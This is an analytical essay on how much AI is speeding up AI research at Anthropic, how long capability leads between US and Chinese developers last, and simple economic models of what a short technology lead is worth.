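Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in the spring, with low confidence, that the true labour uplift was about 1.55. He meant that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having all its staff do everything 1.55 times faster, including meetings and thinking. That is worth more than having 1.55 times as many staff, because a larger team has more to coordinate and some steps must still wait for others. His estimate is an informed guess based partly on conversations with employees and on using the model himself.

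By the autumn, Anthropic employees' own estimates of the uplift from internal models had risen further, to roughly 12-fold, according to informal reports cited by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate the labour uplift from the code figures instead of asking people. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps them with nothing else. In a standard economic formula called a Cobb-Douglas function, their output is then

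research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Eight times as much code and the same amount of other work gives 8^0.5, or 2.83 times as much research.

Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, because researchers change how they spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, they will move to other work as coding gets faster. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extraordinarily fast, which would free up a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all day on it, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

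| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Well | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The estimates are this close together partly by luck, because they are least sensitive to substitution when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, and Anthropic's figure was 8. The eightfold increase also rules out the extreme case where each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. In that case, even instant coding would free only the half of the working day spent coding, so researchers could do twice as much research and would need only twice as much code.

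Kwa then allowed for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, which reduced the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7, with a central estimate of about 2.5. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times faster, the simple calculation would give 3.2 instead of 2.83.

The weak point in counting lines of code is that a line may be worth less than it used to be. AI tends to write longer programs for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. People also use AI to make things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. Coding with an agent can be fun, so researchers may do more of it than is useful.

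Kwa says that some of his colleagues disagree with him. One suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. The formula then gives 2.5^0.5, or about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's estimate. So most of the gap between Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimates depends on how much of the new code is good. Anthropic could check this by having reviewers grade a sample of old and new code without knowing which is which. Kwa's smaller corrections seem too optimistic given how easy code has become to produce, but an uplift well above 1.5 is still quite plausible.

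### Labour and research compute

Faster staff don't speed up an AI developer's progress by the same factor, because they need computing power to test their ideas. Researchers call this research compute, to distinguish it from the training compute that goes into the finished models. Greenblatt's simple model is

software progress = a constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress here means better algorithms, data and training methods, which let a developer get a more capable model from the same training compute. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of software progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by 46%, because the exponent on labour is below one.

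If AI makes the staff four times as productive and research compute stays on its previous path, software progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast. Overall progress speeds up less, because some of it comes from larger training runs. Suppose software used to account for two thirds of progress and AI doesn't affect the remaining third. The new pace is 1/3 + (2/3 × 2.14), or about 1.8 times the old one. Greenblatt guessed that a fourfold uplift would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast.

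The next table applies the same calculation to other labour uplifts. In the last column, the developer raises research compute above its previous path by the same factor as labour.

| Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall progress | Overall progress if research compute rises equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55× | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.4× | 2.0× |
| 4× | 2.1× | 1.8× | 3.0× |
| 10× | 3.5× | 2.7× | 7.0× |

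The first row agrees well with Amodei's estimate of 15–20% in February 2026, but much less well with METR's finding. To get a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI without extra research compute, Anthropic's staff would have to be about 3.7 times as productive. Either the uplift more than doubled in roughly six months, or the spring estimates were too low, or something else contributed. The scores had also been rising faster since October 2025, months before Amodei described the AI contribution as small, which suggests that other causes mattered for at least part of the year.

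Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, infers a larger uplift. She reasons that doubling overall progress through software alone would require software progress to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures. If labour and research compute are equally important, the labour uplift must be the square of that, about 4 to 9 times.

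She then adds a correction for ideas getting harder to find. A company that moves twice as fast also uses up the easy improvements twice as fast, so it needs a growing uplift to keep its new pace. With this correction, her estimate is about tenfold, which she calls very uncertain. She is more impressed than she should be by how closely this matches the 12-fold self-reports, since such reports have been inaccurate before.

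### Tadepalli's objection

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR overstated AI's contribution to that acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but research compute is a separate input. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable. A sensible company would then increase its research compute roughly in proportion to the productivity gain.

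If labour and compute rise by the same factor, Greenblatt's exponents imply that 55% of the combined effect comes from labour and 45% from compute. Applying that split to METR's 80% would attribute 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. The other 20% comes from something else.

Extra research compute would also resolve much of the puzzle about labour uplift. A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires software progress to be about twice as fast, which staff could achieve if they were twice as productive and had twice the research compute. A twofold labour uplift is far easier to reconcile with Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimates than Cotra's tenfold uplift.

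In this argument, the extra compute is an inference from what a sensible company would do, but Anthropic has to buy research chips or take them away from training and paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli accepts this. If each additional chip costs more than the last, the company will add fewer, and more of the credit goes to AI. But the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute for AI's share to reach 80%. Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic was just slow to move its chips. For METR's figure to hold, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which he finds very hard to believe of a company that thinks about computing power constantly.

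METR doesn't seem to have replied publicly. In its defence, Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted the extra research compute as an effect of AI, since the chips became worth adding only because AI had supplied more ideas to test. On that reading, the two sides disagree only about how to account for that compute. METR's method is the right one for estimating what Anthropic's pace would have been without AI, while Tadepalli's is better for predicting the effect of a limit on research compute.

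AI developers have to make a complementary investment in research compute to benefit fully from their own models, just as factories that adopted electric motors had to invest in new layouts. In Greenblatt's model, a developer whose staff become four times as productive makes software progress four times as fast if it can also quadruple its research compute, but only 2.1 times as fast if it can't. A developer may quickly reorganize its staff around a new model and still be unable to use it fully because it can't get enough chips.

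### Whether research compute will hold progress back

METR did not expect a significant shortage of research compute at Anthropic over the next twelve months. Lorica reports that METR also found no other obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time, and Mowshowitz reports that it saw no strong diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind these conclusions.

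The staff's comments are a little less reassuring. According to Barlark, one researcher told METR that the staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Another described trying ten ideas at once to see which worked. Working this way uses a lot of research compute, and the comments fit METR's finding only if Anthropic keeps adding more. Amodei's caution about buying compute could make that difficult.

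METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". People therefore still limit how fast some of the work gets done. Better models could remove that limit while making the shortage of chips more severe.

Greenblatt's formula can't show whether this will happen, because it assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute. Under the formula, 100 times the labour with no additional chips would make software progress almost 13 times as fast. In reality, researchers might run short of compute for experiments long before that, and further help from AI would then achieve almost nothing. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts on this point.

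Past data on software progress are a poor guide because, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns, some estimates could change nearly tenfold under different assumptions. The paper also suggests that much of the measured gain may come from better data and from a few methods that work best in very large training runs. If so, researchers can't find the most valuable improvements with small experiments, and a shortage of compute would slow progress more than the formula implies.

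An AI developer could test this by halving the research compute of a randomly chosen half of its research teams for three months. It would then count how many of each group's improvements still worked in a larger training run. Under Greenblatt's formula, the teams with less compute should make about 27% less progress. A loss of nearly half would mean that they already had more ideas than they could test and that faster staff would add little. Three months may be too short. Teams would drop their least promising experiments first, so the test would probably understate the long-run loss.

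The company would then need to repeat the test with each new model. If halving the compute reduced the teams' progress by 27% with one model and 40% with the next, research compute would be turning into the bottleneck. If the reduction stayed the same, that would support the view that AI will keep accelerating its own development.

Short of running an experiment, Anthropic could tell METR how much its research compute has grown since October 2025 and let METR publish the figure. That would do much to settle the argument with Tadepalli. A similar assessment at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would show whether the faster pace is unique to Anthropic, as nostalgebraist's explanation implies.

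## How long a capability lead lasts

An AI developer that speeds up its research gets a longer lead only if its rivals don't speed up as well. In the first half of 2026, the leading American developers seemed to be within about four months of one another. Chinese models were taking eight or nine months to match a given American model. The four-month figure that people often quote for China comes from a different way of counting.

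### From scores to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index scores models by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The simplest way to convert a gap in scores into time is to divide it by that rate, so a model that trails by 8 points is almost seven months behind.

From January to May 2026, the best closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, scored an average of eight points higher than the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI reports a lag of four months. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of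 the data. This test favors the open model, and the lag grew to six months when they required it to have a higher score outright.

Both figures are measured back from the follower's latest model. A capability lead, as defined here, is the time until rivals have a model as good as the leader's, which can be longer. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a score of 150. The Chinese developer Moonshot passed it with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, more than eight months later. But Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and the first closed model to beat that score came out in November 2025, so measuring back from April gives a lag of only five months. OpenAI's o3 kept its lead over Chinese models for about nine months, until Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026.

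Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models.

### Leads among American developers

The table converts the scores of each company's best released model at the end of May 2026 into months, at 14 points a year.

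| Developer | Best score | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 159.4 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | 155.1 | 3.6 |

These gaps are smaller than the margin of error, since the 90% interval for OpenAI's score runs from about 156 to 167. The order also reverses if one counts Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but made available only to selected organizations. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimates the model's score at 161, which would have put Anthropic about six weeks ahead of OpenAI.

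The order has since changed again. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") (祁, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the latest index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and the best models from OpenAI and Google both score 62. No established method converts that three-point lead into months.

### How far behind China is

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind, as Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The headline refers to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which appeared in July and beat some of the best American models on several benchmarks. The figures below, all from scaling01, show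 how much the estimated lead depends on what is measured.

| Question about the gap in July 2026 | Months |
|---|---|
| How long ago did American models reach Kimi K3's level on the Artificial Analysis index? | 1.2–1.6 |
| How long ago did they reach it on the Epoch index? | 4.4–5.3 |
| How long after its announcement will Moonshot or Z.AI match Mythos Preview? (forecast) | 6.6–12.5 |

The Artificial Analysis index gave a lot of weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 is very good at. Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model on hard mathematics. The forecast extends each company's recent trend, which is based on only a few releases. Its central estimates are close to nine months, similar to the waits for o3 and GPT-5.

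In August 2026 the AI Futures Project cited the Epoch index as showing Chinese models about four months behind, but suspected that the true gap was larger. If the lag were four months, a Chinese model as capable as Mythos Preview should have existed by then, and the group didn't think one did. This is a fair check, but Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, so rivals may take longer to match it than to match a typical model.

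Press reports often give the gap as a percentage of the score. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at 3% in October. Later that month, Artificial Analysis made its tests harder. The best Chinese model now scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, a gap of 28%. The US lead probably didn't grow that much in a few weeks. Percentage gaps shrink when both models get nearly everything right. A model that scores 97 is only 3% ahead of one that scores 94, but it makes half as many mistakes.

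The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed on cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were about four to seven months behind closed models on these tests, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark, in *Import AI 465* (2026)). The gap was somewhat longer on extended simulated attacks, which more closely resemble real attacks.

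### How rivals catch up

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). He found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and generally knew in detail how it worked within about a year. They learned from engineers who changed jobs, from shared suppliers and customers, at conferences, and by taking products apart.

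After learning about an innovation, rivals still had to develop their own version. In an earlier study of 48 products, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) found that imitators took about 70% as long as the innovator had. By these standards, a lead of eight or nine months in AI capability is short. Either information leaks from AI developers faster than it did from the firms Mansfield studied, or rivals discover much of it themselves.

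Developers that are behind can learn some of the leaders' methods by reading about them. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Developers with less computing power can partly make up for it by inventing more efficient methods and copying those of others. Open-weight models save them even more work, because a company can download one and do only the later stages of training. Prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese models, Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

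Staff take knowledge with them when they move. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed people in April 2025, and that summer the company hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on very large pay packages. A year after Llama 4, it released the model that puts it less than four months behind OpenAI in the table. Meta also spent heavily on computing power, so the new staff don't account for all of the improvement.

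Theft could close a gap much faster, since a rival that stole the model would catch up as soon as it could run the copy. The known thefts involved less than a complete model. In 2024, for example, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

Independent discovery is hard to tell apart from copying. The AI-assisted factoring records were set 16 days apart, too quickly for one company to have simply copied the other. Reasoning models are a less clear case. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024 and kept the training method and the models' raw reasoning secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher than o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first two reasoning models. DeepSeek published a method that relied mainly on its own reinforcement learning, but American security agencies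 say the company also trained R1 on material extracted from American models.

### How much distillation matters

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. They consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper.

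Ten billion tokens of text would be less than 0.1% of the nearly 15 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. But developers use such data late in training, when a small amount of good data can have a large effect.

Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which also uses distillation, thinks the technique's importance is exaggerated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from later training on problems whose answers a program can check. Chinese companies could also pay experts in China to write similar data, but distillation is much cheaper. Nathan Lambert takes a middle position in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He thinks distillation can help a company catch up much faster, but that the documented cases had very mixed effects.

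The most direct evidence comes from Z.AI. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing one unnamed person, that Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation. If this is right, distillation was worth at least some weeks to Z.AI, though the company did release a smaller model that month.

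How a rival catches up also affects whether a lead can grow. A rival that learns mainly from the leader's released models may stay about the same number of months behind even if the leader speeds up, because every release gives it something better to copy. A rival that depends on its own research would fall further behind. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning staff in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to stop.

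### What could make leads longer

Rivals can't distil a model until they have access to it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to scaling01, but the company didn't launch the related Claude Fable 5 until June. Measuring Anthropic's lead from the public launch therefore leaves out about three and a half months. Chinese developers presumably also use their models internally before release, but scaling01 thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing adds perhaps a month to the real gap.

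Secrecy about methods has a similar effect. For example, Anthropic had METR's findings redacted partly to avoid helping competitors. Secrecy works less well once a product is released, because rivals then know what is possible and roughly where to look.

Chip controls could lengthen the lead further. Since November 19, 2026, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. According to people who spoke to The Business Times, Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

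Suppose American models improve steadily and each Moonshot model is five months behind on the day it comes out. With six months between releases, the gap grows to 11 months before the next model arrives and averages eight. With a year between releases, it grows to 17 months and averages 11. Releases from other Chinese developers would shorten the wait, but the same rule affects them. With fewer chips for training, each new model might also start further behind.

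The leader's own research could also widen the gap. scaling01 calculates that Anthropic's score has been rising by 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included, compared with 16 for Z.AI and 14 for both OpenAI and Moonshot. If these rates continued, the gap between Anthropic and Z.AI would grow by about nine points a year, and Z.AI would need more than six months to make up each year's increase. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rate falls to 18, so the difference depends heavily on one model with an estimated score.

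### An equal model without equal experience

A rival that matches the leader's model has still had less practice with it. Suppose the insurer gets exclusive use of a new model from its supplier. Its competitors can probably buy one as good from another American developer within two to four months, or download an open-weight equivalent in eight or nine. By then the insurer knows which claims the model gets wrong and has begun to change who approves what. Its competitors can't buy or download that knowledge, just as firms couldn't buy good organization along with their computers, but they have learned something from using earlier models.

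The same is true of AI developers. A company that stole a model would have it at once, but would lack the leader's months of experience using it for research, and perhaps the chips to run it widely. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that even if Chinese models match American ones, the United States has far more computing power to run them. A developer with an equal model and a tenth of the chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies.

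### How to tell whether leads are growing

The best measure of a lead would be how long rivals take to reach each new level of capability. Chinese developers took about nine months to match o3 and eight to match GPT-5, so there is no sign so far that leads are getting longer. Mythos Preview is the next test. If a Chinese model matches it by the end of January 2027, the lead will have lasted under ten months, close to the previous two. If none does until June, it will have lasted about 14 months, much longer than either.

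Government testers could measure a capability lead more reliably by giving every model the same unpublished tests. Developers would also have to tell the testers, in confidence, when each model first became available to their own staff. Otherwise, a company that waited longer to release its models would seem to have a shrinking lead when its real lead was growing.

Comparing American developers with one another would help to explain a growing gap between American and Chinese companies, because the American developers all have plenty of chips and the chip controls don't apply to them. If Chinese companies fell behind while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic stayed close together, the likely causes would be chip controls and better defences against distillation. If one of the three also pulled steadily away from the other two, that would be much stronger evidence that a lead in AI can build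 on itself.

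## Estimating what a short lead can achieve

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much a firm can gain from a lead of a few months. The model below uses made-up numbers for illustration. It begins with two identical firms in a market where nothing else changes, to isolate the effect of absorption time.

### How far ahead the leader gets

Suppose that *t* years after getting a technology, a firm has realized this share of the full gain:

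share realized = 1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*)

The gain rises quickly at first, as the firm makes the easiest changes, and then levels off. The absorption time, *τ*, is the number of years the firm takes to reach 63% of the full gain. After three times as long, it has 95%.

The leader gets the technology *L* years before its rival. The gap between them grows until the rival gets it too. At that moment the rival has none of the gain, so the gap equals the leader's own share:

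largest gap = 1 − exp(−*L*/*τ*)

| Absorption time (*τ*) | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 3 years | 8% | 15% | 28% | 49% |
| 1 year | 22% | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 6 months | 39% | 63% | 86% | 98% |

The peak advantage depends only on the ratio of the lead to the absorption time, so halving the absorption time raises the peak as much as doubling the lead. A firm that absorbs new AI capability in six months gets further ahead with a three-month lead than a firm that takes ten years does with a two-year lead.

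The insurer has a six-month lead and an absorption time of three years, so its largest gap is 15% of the full gain. If the full gain is $10 million a month, the gap is $1.5 million a month. The earlier example, in which the gain built up at a steady rate over 36 months, gave $1.7 million.

As in that example, the lead is worth a total of *L* years of the full gain, whatever the value of *τ*. For the insurer, this total is $60 million, and absorption time affects only when the gain arrives.

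| Absorption time | Total extra gain | Part earned before the rival has the technology | Total valued at the start, with 10% annual interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $60 million | $22 million | $56 million |
| 3 years | $60 million | $4.7 million | $46 million |
| 10 years | $60 million | $1.5 million | $30 million |

A slow leader therefore earns nearly all of its advantage after its rival has the same technology and can start copying its methods.

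### Slow starts and early losses

Many reorganizations produce little at first, speed up once the main pieces are in place and slow down again near the end. An S-shaped (logistic) curve describes this better:

share realized = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*t* − *m*)/*s*))

Here *m* is the time at which the firm has half the gain, and *s* sets how stretched out the curve is. The firm takes about 4.4 times *s* to go from 10% to 90% of the gain. The curve is steepest in the middle, where it rises by 1/(4*s*) a year, so a short lead of *L* years produces a gap of at most about *L*/(4*s*).

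If the insurer needs three years to get from 10% to 90%, *s* is about 0.7 years and the largest gap from a six-month lead is 18%. That gap is close to the previous results, but its timing is quite different. If the midpoint comes 18 months into the reorganization, the gap peaks at 21 months, more than a year after the rival got the same model.

One possible way to estimate *s* is from the adoption of past technologies. Electric motors went from supplying about 5% of the power for machinery in American factories in 1899 to about 80% in 1929, which fits an *s* of about seven years. With that value, a six-month lead would create a gap of less than 2% of the full gain, even when the gap is largest. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a rise in smartphone adoption from 10% to 50% in four years, which implies an *s* of 1.8 years and a largest gap of about 7% for the same lead.

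However, these curves describe diffusion across an industry or a population, not absorption inside one firm. An industry could take three decades to reorganize even if each factory took only a year, because the factories could start at different times. So the 2% is not evidence that a factory with motors could get only slightly ahead of one without them.

A reorganization can also cost money before it pays, as in the productivity J-curve. Suppose the insurer follows the first model but also loses $2 million a month for a year while its staff redesign their work. When the rival gets the AI after six months, the insurer is about $0.5 million a month worse off than the rival. At 12 months, the insurer has finished its redesign and the rival is halfway through its own, so the insurer is $3.3 million a month ahead. That is more than twice the peak without the extra cost, and the lead stays above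 $3 million a month for six months. The insurer's total advantage is still $60 million, since both firms pay for the redesign. If the insurer wants to start a price war, it should probably wait until the redesign is cutting into its rival's profits.

### A lead spent on research

An AI developer that uses its lead for research gains an advantage that doesn't fade in the same way. Suppose a leader and a rival progress at the same pace, with the rival six months behind. At a certain level of capability, AI becomes good enough to double a developer's pace, roughly the change that METR found at Anthropic. The table gives each developer's capability beyond that level, in months of progress at the original pace.

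| Months since the leader's pace doubled | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Gap in capability | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 months |
| 3 | 6 | −3 | 9 | 6 months |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 months |
| 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 6 months |

The gap in capability doubles to 12 and stays there, because the rival's pace also doubles once it reaches the same level. The rival remains six months behind throughout, even if the pace doubles again at level 12 and the gap grows to 24.

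The insurer's lead produced a temporary difference in monthly income, whereas the developer's extra progress adds up to a lasting difference in what its AI can do. The rival is still only six months behind, so whether that difference matters depends on what the developer can do with the better model in those six months.

The example assumes that a developer absorbs each model at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper from September 2026, comes close to this assumption. It argues that developers can use improved AI in research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. A short delay changes the gap little. If the extra pace builds up with an absorption time of three months, the gap is 9.4 instead of 12 after six months, and it approaches 12 later.

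Who else can use the model matters much more. If the leader releases it immediately and it speeds up the rival's research equally, both double their pace on the same day. The gap in capability stays at six, but the lead in time falls to three months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on competing AI firms, similarly finds that waiting longer to release a capability lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

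The effect is larger still if progress keeps accelerating. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a slightly slower path, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months. The leader takes 15 months to get halfway and three more to finish. By Gan's formula, a rival following the same path six months later would be 29% of the way when the leader finished. The gap would have grown from about 6% of the distance to 71%, although the rival stayed six months behind.

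### How long the leader could stop

A developer may want to use its lead for something other than more research, such as shifting its chips to serving paying customers or pausing to make its models safer. Gan therefore distinguishes the lead in time from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop advancing and remain ahead.

Catch-up time can be longer than the lead, because part of a rival's progress comes from learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If the rival's own research runs at a constant speed *a* and learning closes a share *d* of the gap *G* each month, then

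catch-up time = ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) / *d*

If a rival is six months behind and has been keeping pace, with 20% of its progress coming from its own research and 80% from the leader, then *G* is 6, *a* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.8/6, or about 0.133. The catch-up time is about 12 months, twice the lead.

Gan's full model, in which research accelerates, also starts from a 12-month catch-up time. If the rival instead had as much computing power as the leader and relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months. A developer can therefore stop for much longer before being caught if its rivals mostly copy it than if it has an equal rival. These results describe a scenario, though. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the share of progress that comes from copying follows from those two figures.

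### Changing the assumptions

The model of the insurer and its rival makes four generous assumptions: both companies absorb the technology equally fast, the full gain is fixed, customers are free to leave, and nobody can keep the technology from anyone else. The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from a six-month lead, a three-year absorption time and a full gain of $10 million a month.

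| Change | Effect on the leader | What happens after the rival gets the same technology |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million in total | The gap closes |
| The leader absorbs in two years | $180 million in total | The gap closes |
| The rival absorbs in two years | −$60 million in total | The rival overtakes within a year |
| The leader gets a new model first every year | Eventually about $5 million a month on average | The gap lasts while the leader keeps getting models first |
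| Half of the largest monthly gap becomes permanent | $0.8 million a month for good | The gap never fully closes |
| The rival can't get the technology | Up to $10 million a month | Depends on whether the rival is still in business |

A difference in absorption speed can matter more than the lead, as can outside help that only one firm gets. In this model, cutting a year from a firm's absorption time helps it as much as adding a year to its lead. But faster absorption isn't decisive on its own, because the slower firm eventually absorbs the capability too.

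In the fourth row, the gain is no longer fixed. Each year brings a new model that eventually adds another $10 million a month, and the insurer always gets it six months early. The gaps from earlier models are still closing when new ones open. The insurer's lead eventually averages $5 million a month, whatever its absorption time, though a slow absorber takes much longer to reach that figure. This lead isn't decisive either, since it starts to disappear once the insurer loses its early access.

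Slow absorption does protect rivals when a lead can lock in customers. If the insurer can win customers permanently only while it is far ahead, its largest gap over rivals matters more than the total over time. Keeping half of that gap is worth $0.8 million a month if absorption takes three years, and $3.2 million a month, or about $380 million over ten years, if it takes six months.

Lock-in can be weak even among AI developers' own customers. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where a buyer can switch models by changing one line of text. A leading model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks and fell by about 96% in a year, and newer models from rival developers took about four fifths of what it lost. Software developers switched models fastest, while a leading model's share of translation work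 didn't decline.

A developer can stay ahead longer than any single model can. Anthropic had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, partly because it kept releasing strong models. When a release put a developer ahead, Zhang and colleagues detected no decline in the extra revenue over the following year, but the margin of error was wide. OpenRouter's users are also the buyers most able to switch models. Large companies that have tested a model carefully and built it into their systems probably switch more slowly, and the data don't cover them.

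Even a large gap may not ruin a competitor. Suppose the insurer absorbs the model in six months, so its advantage peaks at $6.3 million a month. If it uses the whole advantage to cut prices, matching those cuts costs its rival the same amount. A rival that normally earns $4 million a month would lose money for less than six months, and about $7 million in all. Unless it was already close to bankruptcy, a company with modest reserves would survive, and the insurer would have given up its extra profit for nothing.

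Blocking rivals is the most powerful change and the hardest to arrange. An exclusive contract that extended the insurer's lead from six months to five years would raise its largest gap from 15% to 81%. But rivals can also shorten a lead. If one stole the model after a month, a fast absorber's largest gap would fall from 63% to 15%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a huge lead is unlikely if well-resourced thieves can't be stopped and know how to use and improve what they steal. It also predicts that governments that fear domination will consider sabotage or military attacks against the leader.

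An AI developer's lead is much more durable if its rivals can't match its pace. Suppose a shortage of chips holds the rival in the research example to 1.5 times its former pace while the leader continues at twice its own. Two years after the rival speeds up, the gap in capability has grown from 12 to 24 and the lead in time from six months to 12. The lead keeps growing as long as the difference in pace persists. This is the clearest way for a short lead to become decisive, but most of the advantage comes from the chips, because a developer with more of them would eventually pull ahead even if it had started level.

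A short lead is decisive only if the insurer absorbs the model in months, wins most of the valuable customers during that time and keeps them once its rivals have the same model. Otherwise, the insurer needs a way to keep the model from its rivals until they have left the market.

### Published estimates

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a lead of a given number of months is worth to one firm. The closest is Sytsma's study for RAND, which models whole economies. In the model, a leader and a follower differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and how much computing hardware they have. The leader's advantage lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with widely varying assumptions.

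The leader's advantage eventually disappeared in 20–24% of the simulations, regardless of how long the lead was. A longer lead mainly made the gap larger. When investment adjusted quickly, the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's rose from 46% with a three-month lead to 62% with a 24-month lead. When investment adjusted slowly, it rose from 39% to 58%. Slow adjustment delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it, much as slow absorption spreads the insurer's gain over time.

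These percentages depend heavily on the range of assumptions. They are not probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts. The most important assumption is the rate at which a gap in AI quality grows or shrinks by itself. Sytsma drew this rate evenly from the range −0.3 to 0.5 a year, so in about 62% of the runs better AI made the gap grow. Those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. The model also assumes that AI can do all human work and is safe to deploy.

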